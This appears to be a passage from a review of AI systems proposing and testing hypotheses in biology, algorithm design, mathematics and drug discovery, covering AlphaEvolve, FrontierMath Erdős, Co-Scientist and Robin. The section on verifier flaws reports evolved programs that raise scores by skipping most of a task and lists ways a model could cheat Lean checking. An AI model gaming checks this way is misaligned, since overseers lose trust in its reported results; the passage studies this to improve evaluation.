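How much Opus 5 checked depended on the harness. LatchBio compared 508 pairs of attempts, each with one attempt in Claude Code and one in a harness called Pi. In Claude Code, Opus 5 wrote about three times as much reasoning and was more likely to examine the setup of the problem. In one task, Opus 5 in Claude Code first considered whether the cell labels revealed which donor the cells came from, but in Pi it went straight to grouping the cells.

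The extra reasoning made little difference to accuracy. The verdict was the same in Claude Code and Pi for 87% of pairs. The remaining 13%, about 66 pairs, split roughly evenly, so the model's extra reasoning in Claude Code corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. According to LatchBio, Pi cost about a quarter as much as Claude Code.

Two of the disagreements show how this can happen. In one, the task was to count the subtypes of a white blood cell that were present. In Pi, Opus 5 grouped the cells once and answered four. In Claude Code, it repeated the grouping at 13 levels of detail on resampled data, found that one group consisted of stuck-together cells, and gave the correct answer, two.

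In the other task, Opus 5 had to work out how specific a marker gene was to one type of cell. In Pi, it calculated 19.6%, which was correct. In Claude Code, it got about the same number, but then decided that stray genetic material must have contaminated the samples. It reported 85% without confirming this, though it admitted some doubt. In the first task, by contrast, it used more calculations to test its suspicion.

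## Algorithm design: proposing programs and scoring them automatically

In algorithm design, an agent hypothesizes that a new program does some job better than existing ones. It usually has a sure way to find out whether it is right, because a verifier can run the program and measure the result. An agent that suspects contamination in a biological dataset often has no such check.

Automatic scoring gives algorithm design the cleanest measurements of hypothesis generation, because it needs neither a judge's opinion nor a hidden answer. The score also partly establishes novelty, since a program that beats the best published result can't be a copy of it. But people still choose the problem and write the verifier, and their choices can affect the result more than the search does.

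### One cycle of the search

Most systems in this field run some version of the following loop:

1. Run a simple starting program through the verifier, and store the program and its score in a database.
2. Choose a few good programs from the database, and put them in a prompt with their scores and a description of the task.
3. Ask a language model to write a changed program.
4. Run the new program through the verifier.
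5. Store it if it is valid and scores well, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In the notation of *FrugalEvo* (2026), steps 3 and 4 are

*x*ₜ₊₁ ~ *G*(· | *C*(*D*ₜ)),  *E*(*x*ₜ₊₁) = (*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁)

Here *D* is the database, *C* builds the prompt from it, *G* is the model and *x* is the new program. The verifier *E* returns a score *s* and other feedback *a*. The sign ~ means the model samples the program at random, so the same prompt can produce different programs.

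Suppose the task is to pack items into bins that hold 10 units each. The items arrive one at a time, and the program has to place each one before it sees the next. The score is the total number of bins the program uses for two lists of items, and lower is better. The database already contains two rules. "First fit" puts an item in the first bin with room for it. "Best fit" puts it in the bin that will have the least room left.

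| Rule | Bins for 6, 7, 3, 4 | Bins for 5, 6, 2, 3, 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Best fit | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| New rule | 2 | 2 | 4 |

On the first list, first fit puts the 3 with the 6, which leaves no room for the 4. On the second, best fit puts the 2 with the 6 and the 3 with the 5, and again the 4 needs a new bin. The model sees both rules and a record of where each item went, and proposes a combination:

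```python
def choose_bin(item, rooms):
    for i, room in enumerate(rooms):
        if room == item:      # fills the bin exactly
            return i
    for i, room in enumerate(rooms):
        if room >= item:      # otherwise, first fit
            return i
    return None               # open a new bin
```

The verifier counts four bins, and the new rule goes into the database. Four is the minimum, since the items in each list add up to 20. A real verifier would use many more lists and hold some back, because a rule can do well on two lists by luck.

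A search that keeps only the best program could get stuck, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two common remedies. One is to evolve several separate populations, called islands. The other is to keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

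### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The approach goes back to FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch found better rules for bin packing and new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points a grid can contain with no three in a line. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares it with its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025). FunSearch changed a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples.

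Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system whose programs Google uses internally. One is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers, a problem much like bin packing. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and had been in use for over a year when the company announced it. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small program that does one basic operation on a chip) by 23%, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%.

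A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, in two days instead of months, and had reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. These are the company's own figures for a product that has been on general sale since July 2026. They are still better evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because a scheduling rule that failed on real jobs is unlikely to have stayed in use for a year.

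### The 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents 48 as the first improvement in 56 years for matrices of complex numbers.

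Critics can point to an older method that also needs 48. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd used the identity

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂

Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, which form two pairs. The first term on the right takes one multiplication per pair, or 32 in all. The products *a*₁*a*₂ depend only on the row and the products *b*₁*b*₂ only on the column, so the method can reuse them. Each set adds 8 multiplications, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

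But the identity holds only if *b*₂*a*₂ equals *a*₂*b*₂, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices. A fast 4×4 method is useful mainly because it can be applied repeatedly. A program can divide a huge matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, treat each block as a single entry, and use the same method to multiply the blocks. Winograd's method fails here because the entries are matrices, while Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's still work.

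The saving compounds with each level of blocks. The work for an *n*×*n* matrix grows as *n* to the power log₄49 (about 2.807) with 49 multiplications per level, and log₄48 (about 2.792) with 48. A matrix with about a million rows would take ten levels and need 19% fewer multiplications. The practical gain could be much smaller, because this count excludes additions and the time spent moving data.

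AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had already found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, but only in binary arithmetic, in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method is a real advance for complex matrices when the order of multiplication matters, but it was not the first to multiply 4×4 matrices with so few multiplications.

### The mathematical problems

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, it reported testing the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in roughly 75% of cases, beat it in 20% and fell short in the rest. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then extended the list to 67 problems. They report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most, beat it on several and fell short on some.

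These shares don't estimate how much of mathematics the system could do. Some of the 67 problems already had proven best answers, so the system could at most match them. Most of the problems also involve finding an object with a good numerical score, such as a dense packing, which suits the method. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

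Most of the evolved programs search for an object rather than construct it directly. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A call to the model is slow and uses a lot of compute, but the resulting program can then search through millions of candidates with little compute.

In another mode, AlphaEvolve had to write a single construction that works for every problem size, which is closer to forming a scientific hypothesis. One problem involved Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, and the aim was to make the set small. The set lies in a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime number and lines that leave one side re-enter at the other. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛ points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This improves on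 the earlier bound only in the terms smaller than *p*².

The verifier could test the construction on only finitely many primes, so a good score was evidence for the general claim but did not prove it. A second Google system, Deep Think, then produced a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, put it in a form that a computer could check. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so people had to check them.

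People also contributed to the search. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve's constructions were at first much worse than the best known one. When the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it soon found much better constructions and eventually matched that size. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem.

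By one estimate, preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve takes no more than a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Both accounts can be accurate, since writing a first verifier is much quicker than finding out what it should measure. AlphaEvolve's results are therefore weak evidence about what a model would discover on its own.

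### Evolution against repeated sampling

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether a model that writes thousands of programs can find a good one without evolution. They used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Because AlphaEvolve's code is private, they compared two simple baselines with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. Random sampling asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

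Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six, including two ties each. The table gives four of the results, with AlphaEvolve's for reference.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
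| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. None of the $20 searches came close to AlphaEvolve's 593, so sampling at this price doesn't match AlphaEvolve on every problem. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much larger, and its prompts probably contained more expert advice. The gap therefore doesn't show that evolution was responsible for the better result.

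Expert advice in the prompt can make a search system look better than it is. ShinkaEvolve's usual circle-packing prompt includes the best known result and hints about where to put large circles. The system reached its published result in three of three runs with that prompt, compared with one of three with a plain prompt. If two research teams use different prompts, a comparison of their systems may mostly measure the effect of the hints.

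Changing the problem's formulation, which people choose in these systems, helped more than any choice of search method. Under the original formulation, every method improved the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

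Other work supports evolution more strongly. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) also trained the model on the scores during the search. This beat a FunSearch-style search that sampled the same number of programs, but the training required additional compute.

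These results suggest that building on earlier programs often helps, but they give little support to the elaborate methods for choosing which ones to build on. But Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and single runs can mislead. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each, with 200 steps per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centers, one of them, EvoX, had the worst expected result from one run and the best from 40. A claim that one method beats another therefore needs a stated budget.

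### Tests that compare models

AlphaEvolve's results depend on the whole system, so they are weak evidence of how models differ. Georgiev and colleagues found that, on one of their easier problems, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one to beat the published result, but still cost less. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

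AlgoTune and ALE-Bench, both from 2025, compare models on fixed sets of tasks. In AlgoTune, a model receives a working program, often built on a standard scientific library, and must write a faster one that still produces correct results. The score is the speed-up. ALE-Bench uses problems from programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, such as planning routes or schedules, for which nobody knows the best solution. Because people entered the same contests, testers can see where a model would have ranked among them.

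A speed-up is an objective score, but it doesn't show where the gain came from. Translating a slow Python loop into a compiled language can make a program many times faster without any new idea. AlgoTune found that the models of 2025 mostly made such changes and did not invent new algorithms.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs the problems on a website, chose the conjectures from those still open in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The model could run programs and search an offline collection of 476,000 papers. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

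A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

On these scores alone, Astra's lead over any one of the other models could easily be luck. If two equally good models produced two solutions between them, one of them would get both about half the time. The repeated attempts are better evidence, because Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models each failed both problems, but they had only one attempt at each.

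Astra solved three more problems in these additional attempts, some of which had larger budgets or a different setup. This brought the total to five of 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. Astra solved two of the three additional problems in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt understates what it can do on some problems. This is probably not true of most problems, because 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures produced no solutions.

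One of the three had been open since 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture.

Astra did this during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed the solution from the score because of its cost. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the harness had used Sol's. Astra's turned out to be about twice as high, which brought the cost of the solution to $405. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that Astra might have worked differently if it had been told how little money was left.

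In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database in which 1% to 2% of AI attempts at Erdős problems had succeeded, mostly on the easier ones. Astra's later success rate of 3% is about as low, but it is on problems chosen for their difficulty.

Requiring a Lean proof probably makes the benchmark underestimate mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the Lean work went into rebuilding a known result that Lean's library lacked.

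Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 can't be compared with Astra's two, because this count includes solutions by anyone with any budget. The solutions may also contaminate the scores of models trained after October, so Epoch AI plans to leave out solved problems when it compares such models.

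People proposed all 68 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the benchmark tests only whether models can solve problems, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics.

### When the verifier has a flaw

Oved and colleagues found that a program could raise its score on a published benchmark by skipping part of the task. The task is to schedule 300 database transactions, in three groups of 100, so that they finish quickly. The score is 10⁶ / (1 + *m*), where *m* is the total time taken. The verifier checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that every transaction appeared.

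| Search method | Best score | Time taken | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |

The only program that did the whole job came last. AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled one transaction from each group and dropped the other 297.

The fault also distorted the averages. AdaEvolve had the best average for a single run, 4,766 against 4,255 for EvoX, but two of its 40 runs used this trick. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, below EvoX's average. Someone who ran AdaEvolve once or twice would probably have missed both the trick and the high score. Oved and colleagues therefore recommend many runs, partly to test the verifier.

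Longer searches make such faults more likely to matter. The search keeps whatever scores highest, so once a program exploits a fault, the system stores it and shows it to the model as a good example. Georgiev and colleagues saw this too. Some of their problems required a function that is never negative, but a verifier can check that only at a limited number of points, so a search can find a function that dips below zero between them.

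A verifier can also reject correct answers. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a related benchmark with a handwritten verifier for each problem, dropped two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions.

Lean removes much of this risk, because one well-tested program checks every proof. A model could still try to cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, by assuming the result as an axiom, or by switching off part of the checking. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a separate program called Comparator rechecks each proof on a clean system that the agent can't reach, and confirms that it proves the original statement using only the permitted axioms.

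That statement must also mean what the mathematician intended. Lean code for 50 of the conjectures already existed, and Epoch AI used AI to write code for the other 18, which Bloom then reviewed. A checker can't catch a mistake at this stage. In an earlier project, an agent worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers. "Density" has several technical meanings, and the agent disproved the claim under one and proved it under another. The question is still open under a third.

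## Drug discovery: from proposed target to laboratory result

A computer can check a proof in Lean, but researchers have to test a hypothesis about a drug in cells, then in animals, and finally in patients. Each stage costs more than the last, and success at one stage is weak evidence that the drug will succeed at the next.

A researcher seeking a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a leading cause of blindness, might begin by proposing a disease mechanism, such as cells at the back of the eye failing to clear away waste. The researcher then names a target, a molecule that a drug could act on to help the cells clear more waste, and a candidate compound that acts on it. A cell assay measures whether the compound has the intended effect in a dish, and an animal experiment tests whether it works in a living body. A clinical trial is still needed to test whether it helps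 patients, because a compound could make cells in a dish clear more waste without improving anyone's sight.

The table shows how far some prominent AI results have progressed. Google developed Co-Scientist, and the research organization FutureHouse developed Robin. None of the reports includes a test of the system's hypothesis in animals or patients.

| Result | Furthest stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
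| Co-Scientist on leukemia | Cell assay | Four of eight single drugs inhibited leukemia cells |
| Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis | Cell assay | Two of three proposals worked in miniature liver tissue |
| Co-Scientist on bacterial genes | Mechanism | The top hypothesis matched an unpublished finding |
| Robin on dry AMD | Cell assay | Retinal cells took up more particles |
| Kosmos | Analysis of data and papers | Experts checked individual statements |
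| Anthropic's enzyme system | No disease mechanism yet | A DNA pattern whose function is unknown |

### How Co-Scientist works

A researcher gives Co-Scientist a goal in ordinary language, with any constraints. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a set of agents, all built on Gemini 2.0 models, that repeat the following cycle:

1. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
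2. A reflection agent reviews each draft for errors and novelty.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, in a tournament.
4. An evolution agent revises the top-ranked hypotheses, for example by combining or simplifying them.
5. A meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and passes them to the other agents.

Another agent groups similar ideas, and a supervisor decides how much computing each job gets. When the reflection agent had no search tool, the system produced hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible.

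The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard form, if hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A 200-point lead means A should win about 76% of the time. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and an unexpected result changes the ratings more.

Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses that Co-Scientist wrote late in a run had higher ratings than the early ones. This doesn't show that the later hypotheses were more likely to be true, because the ratings come from a language model's comparisons of the hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not based on an independent ground truth.

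Experts also ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 biomedical goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random rankings would average 2.5, so its lead was slim. The other three systems were models from late 2024 and early 2025.

### Leukemia drugs in cell lines

Drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs, suits a system that can process a large literature because much of the evidence is already published. Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for possible cancer treatments. Oncologists reviewed its top 30 candidates for acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and chose five for laboratory testing.

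Three of the five drugs (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukemia cells, and the other two had little or no effect. Binimetinib had the most striking result. Its IC₅₀, the concentration that inhibits growth by half, was as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in the leukemia lines, with one exception, and much higher in TK6, a non-cancerous blood cell line used as the control.

But in an earlier phase II trial, binimetinib alone had limited effect in heavily treated patients whose leukemia had a RAS mutation. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which is a reasonable response to that result. However, in a separate analysis of how doctors might use the drug, the system recommended it for frail, heavily treated patients because it interacts less with common antifungal drugs. That group overlaps with the trial's patients.

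Gottweis and colleagues then asked the system for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukemia. Experts picked three from its list, and one, KIRA6, inhibited several leukemia cell lines.

| Cell line | IC₅₀ of KIRA6 | Sensitivity compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 nM | 18 times more sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 nM | 1.25 times more sensitive |
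| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | – |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 nM | 4.8 times less sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 nM | 9.7 times less sensitive |

The paper emphasizes the 18-fold difference for KG-1a, but in two of the four leukemia lines, a dose that inhibits the cancer cells by half would inhibit the control cells by more than half. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 might suit one subtype of the disease, but a single favorable cell line is weak evidence for that. According to Co-Scientist, other researchers had studied KIRA6's target in this leukemia, though not this compound, and it rated its hypothesis as moderately novel.

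The last leukemia test concerned seven drug combinations. Two drugs are synergistic if they work better together than their separate effects would predict. For pairs, the researchers used a combination index,

CI = *d*₁/*D*₁ + *d*₂/*D*₂

where *D*₁ is the dose of the first drug that produces a certain effect alone, *d*₁ is its dose in a combination with the same effect, and *D*₂ and *d*₂ are the same for the second drug. If the drugs need 10 and 20 units alone but only 3 and 6 units together, the index is 0.6. Anything below 1 counts as synergy. Five of the seven combinations were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells and three in KG-1a cells, but only two were synergistic in both.

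*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests a suitably modest description of such results: the candidates "received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". In vitro means outside a living body.

### Liver tissue and a bacterial puzzle

Researchers used Co-Scientist to look for a new target for treating liver fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the liver. It proposed proteins that change how genes are switched on and off, along with drugs that act on them. Experts chose the three top-ranked proposals and tested them in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that imitate the organ. Two of the three had a significant effect on fibrosis without harming the cells. One of the effective drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators had already approved for a type of cancer.

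Organoids are closer to a real liver than a single cell line is, so this result is somewhat stronger than the leukemia results. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) describes later liver work by Filippo Menolascina, who used Co-Scientist to look for drug combinations and for reasons the approved drug resmetirom helps only some patients. This is the developer's account of a user's project, so it isn't an independent replication.

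The bacterial test measured whether Co-Scientist could rediscover an unpublished finding. It concerned cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria in a protein shell, like a virus, and carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had already worked out how the same cf-PICIs could reach many species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked for an explanation. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of various phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which lets them enter more kinds of host. This matched the group's main finding.

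Critics objected that earlier papers contained hints of the answer. In 2023, Penadés's group had reported that cf-PICIs make their own shells but take their tails from phages, and Co-Scientist could search the open literature. The reply is that knowing where the tails come from doesn't by itself explain how cf-PICIs cross between species. The system still had to infer that tails from different phages would let cf-PICIs enter different hosts.

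The reply is fair, but the objection limits what the test can show. Co-Scientist generated a real hypothesis by connecting published findings that the literature hadn't yet connected. However, it had those findings to start from, and its users already knew that the question had a good answer. The test is also a single case, so it doesn't show how often the system would succeed on similar puzzles.

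### Robin and dry AMD

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that analyzes experimental results and uses them to propose new experiments. Two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyzes data. OpenAI's o4-mini writes the hypotheses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges them in pairs.

Given only the disease's name, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms, each with a cell assay to test it. The top-ranked plan was to help the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells at the back of the eye, engulf more waste. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers and listed 30 existing compounds that might have this effect. The researchers tested the top five candidates, one of which was a mixture of two compounds.

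The researchers treated a standard line of RPE cells with each candidate and, an hour later, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them. After three more hours, a machine measured the glow of thousands of individual cells. The control cells received only DMSO, the solvent. Robin had suggested using fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, which are closer to the waste that RPE cells normally clear, but the researchers used beads because they had them on hand.

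Y-27632, a compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased the uptake. One of the papers Robin had found already reported this effect in RPE cells from human donors. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells. ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats, was three times as active, which may point to another target.

Using these results, Robin proposed a second set of drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it increased uptake 7.5-fold compared with DMSO, while a person who analyzed the same data got 1.75-fold.

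That is a large discrepancy for the main result. The human analysis also subtracted background glow, which doesn't explain the gap because the background was minimal and subtracting the same amount from both groups would make the ratio larger. Both analyses found an increase, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Finch's answers can also vary between runs on the same data, so Robin can run it ten times and look for a consensus.

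Ghareeb and colleagues also concluded that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, and took this as a sign that Robin had improved its hypothesis between rounds. However, they used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need several doses.

Other researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for wet AMD, a different form of the disease. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, Robin was the first to propose them for dry AMD because of their effect on waste uptake. As with the bacterial puzzle, the new step was connecting published findings.

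*Nature* published papers on both systems on 19 May 2026 (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues report in a same-day update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) that the new version includes tests in primary human RPE cells. These cells come directly from human tissue and are a better model of the eye than a laboratory cell line. The new version also highlights a second compound, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm and which nobody had proposed for AMD. But the original team did this work, and peer reviewers do not repeat experiments, so an independent group has yet to confirm the effect.

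People chose which candidates to test, replaced the proposed test material, and told Finch what kind of analysis to run, although Rodriques and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven. Finch also needed carefully written prompts from experts to be reliable. Robin called its tools in nearly the same order every time, so its developers replaced the free-running agent with a fixed script. The result is therefore better evidence that models can fill in the steps of a research plan than that they can choose the steps.

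### How accurate Kosmos's statements are

*Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that runs many agents in parallel and coordinates them through a shared record of their findings. The system's reports link each claim to its source. Experts checked a sample of statements from the reports by repeating the analysis or consulting the literature, then marked each one as supported, refuted or unsure. They found 79.4% of the sample accurate.

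This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on how impressive the overall story sounds. But errors compound, as in long agent tasks, and a conclusion that rests on three independent statements would have all three right only half the time. The figure also combines statements about data, literature and interpretation, and a wrong interpretation can make a conclusion wrong even if every calculation is correct.

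The scoring procedure may have helped the system a little. When an expert was unsure because a statement was badly formed, the evaluators clarified it or added information, then asked the expert for a definite verdict. The score therefore partly reflects these revised statements, while an ordinary user would have to make sense of the originals.

### What a missing comparison group hides

The DMSO control in Robin's assay helps show whether ripasudil had an effect that the solvent alone did not. The TK6 cells in Co-Scientist's assay help show whether KIRA6 affected cancer cells more than other cells. Neither control tests how well the AI system chooses drugs. For Co-Scientist, that would require testing drugs it didn't choose.

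Four of the eight single drugs from Co-Scientist worked in at least one leukemia line. This would be impressive only if few drugs inhibit leukemia cells in a dish. With a sample of only eight drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 16% to 84%.

Human selection makes the hit rate even harder to interpret. Oncologists used their knowledge of the disease to pick the first five drugs from a list of 30. They might have picked equally good drugs from a textbook, or the 25 they didn't pick might have worked just as well. The same problem affects the drug combinations, some of which contain drugs that are potent against these cells on their own.

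A fair test would mix the system's choices with drugs drawn at random from the same list and drugs experts chose without AI, and hide the source of each from the people running the assay. Si and colleagues did this with research ideas, and the AI ideas lost their early lead. In drug discovery it would cost more, but the extra expense for cell assays would be modest compared with that of an animal study.

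Clinical trials of "AI-designed" drugs provide little evidence about what frontier models can do. Many of these drugs came from specialized models, which are trained on data such as molecular structures and can't read a paper or plan an experiment. If such a drug helps patients, its success is evidence about the specialized model, the chosen target and the chemists who refined the compound, but hardly about whether a frontier model could have proposed the drug. A frontier model might use a specialized model as a tool, but to measure what the frontier model added, testers would have to compare it with chemists using the same tool. Trials also take years, so even if a frontier model did propose a drug, its developer would have long since replaced the model by the time the results arrived.

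### LifeSciBench and MedChemBench

Benchmarks can compare current models quickly because they require only a written answer. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) presents 750 tasks by 173 scientists with experience in the biotechnology or drug industry. The tasks include designing experiments, troubleshooting assays and judging whether laboratory evidence is likely to carry over to patients. The model may search the internet and gets any files it needs, but it writes a single response and receives no feedback.

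Each task has its own rubric, with 25 criteria on average. In one task, the model receives a map of gene activity in a slice of a cervical tumor. It must sort the spots on the map into four groups, say which groups are cancerous, and recommend the "1–2 most promising" targeted therapies. The rubric gives 10 points for finding that two groups are tumor, and 5 points each for recommending the targets NECTIN4 and HER3. It also gives points for naming three other targets, so a model that followed the instruction and discussed only NECTIN4 and HER3 would lose at least 15 points. Reviewers were supposed to remove criteria that the question doesn't ask for.

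A response passes a LifeSciBench task if it earns at least 70% of the points. In June 2026, OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of tasks and earned 57.6% of the points on average. GPT-5.5 came next, with 25.7% and 51.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks, 28.1% of those with files or links, and only 14.8% of those that required a numerical answer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026). Scientists often need an exact answer that a plausible discussion can't replace, such as a DNA sequence to order from a supplier.

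OpenAI has since reported scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, including on MedChemBench, an internal benchmark whose name suggests medicinal chemistry. The last column shows Astra's gain over Sol as a share of the gap between Sol's score and 100%.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 | 1% |
| MedChemBench | 47.4% | 49.3% | 1.9 | 4% |
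| Terminal-Bench-Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 54% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | 86% |

The LifeSciBench figures are probably average rubric scores, since a pass rate near 60% would be a huge jump from June. If so, the 0.4-point gain could easily be due to chance. GeneBench-Pro, the other biology benchmark in OpenAI's results, also shows a fairly small gain.

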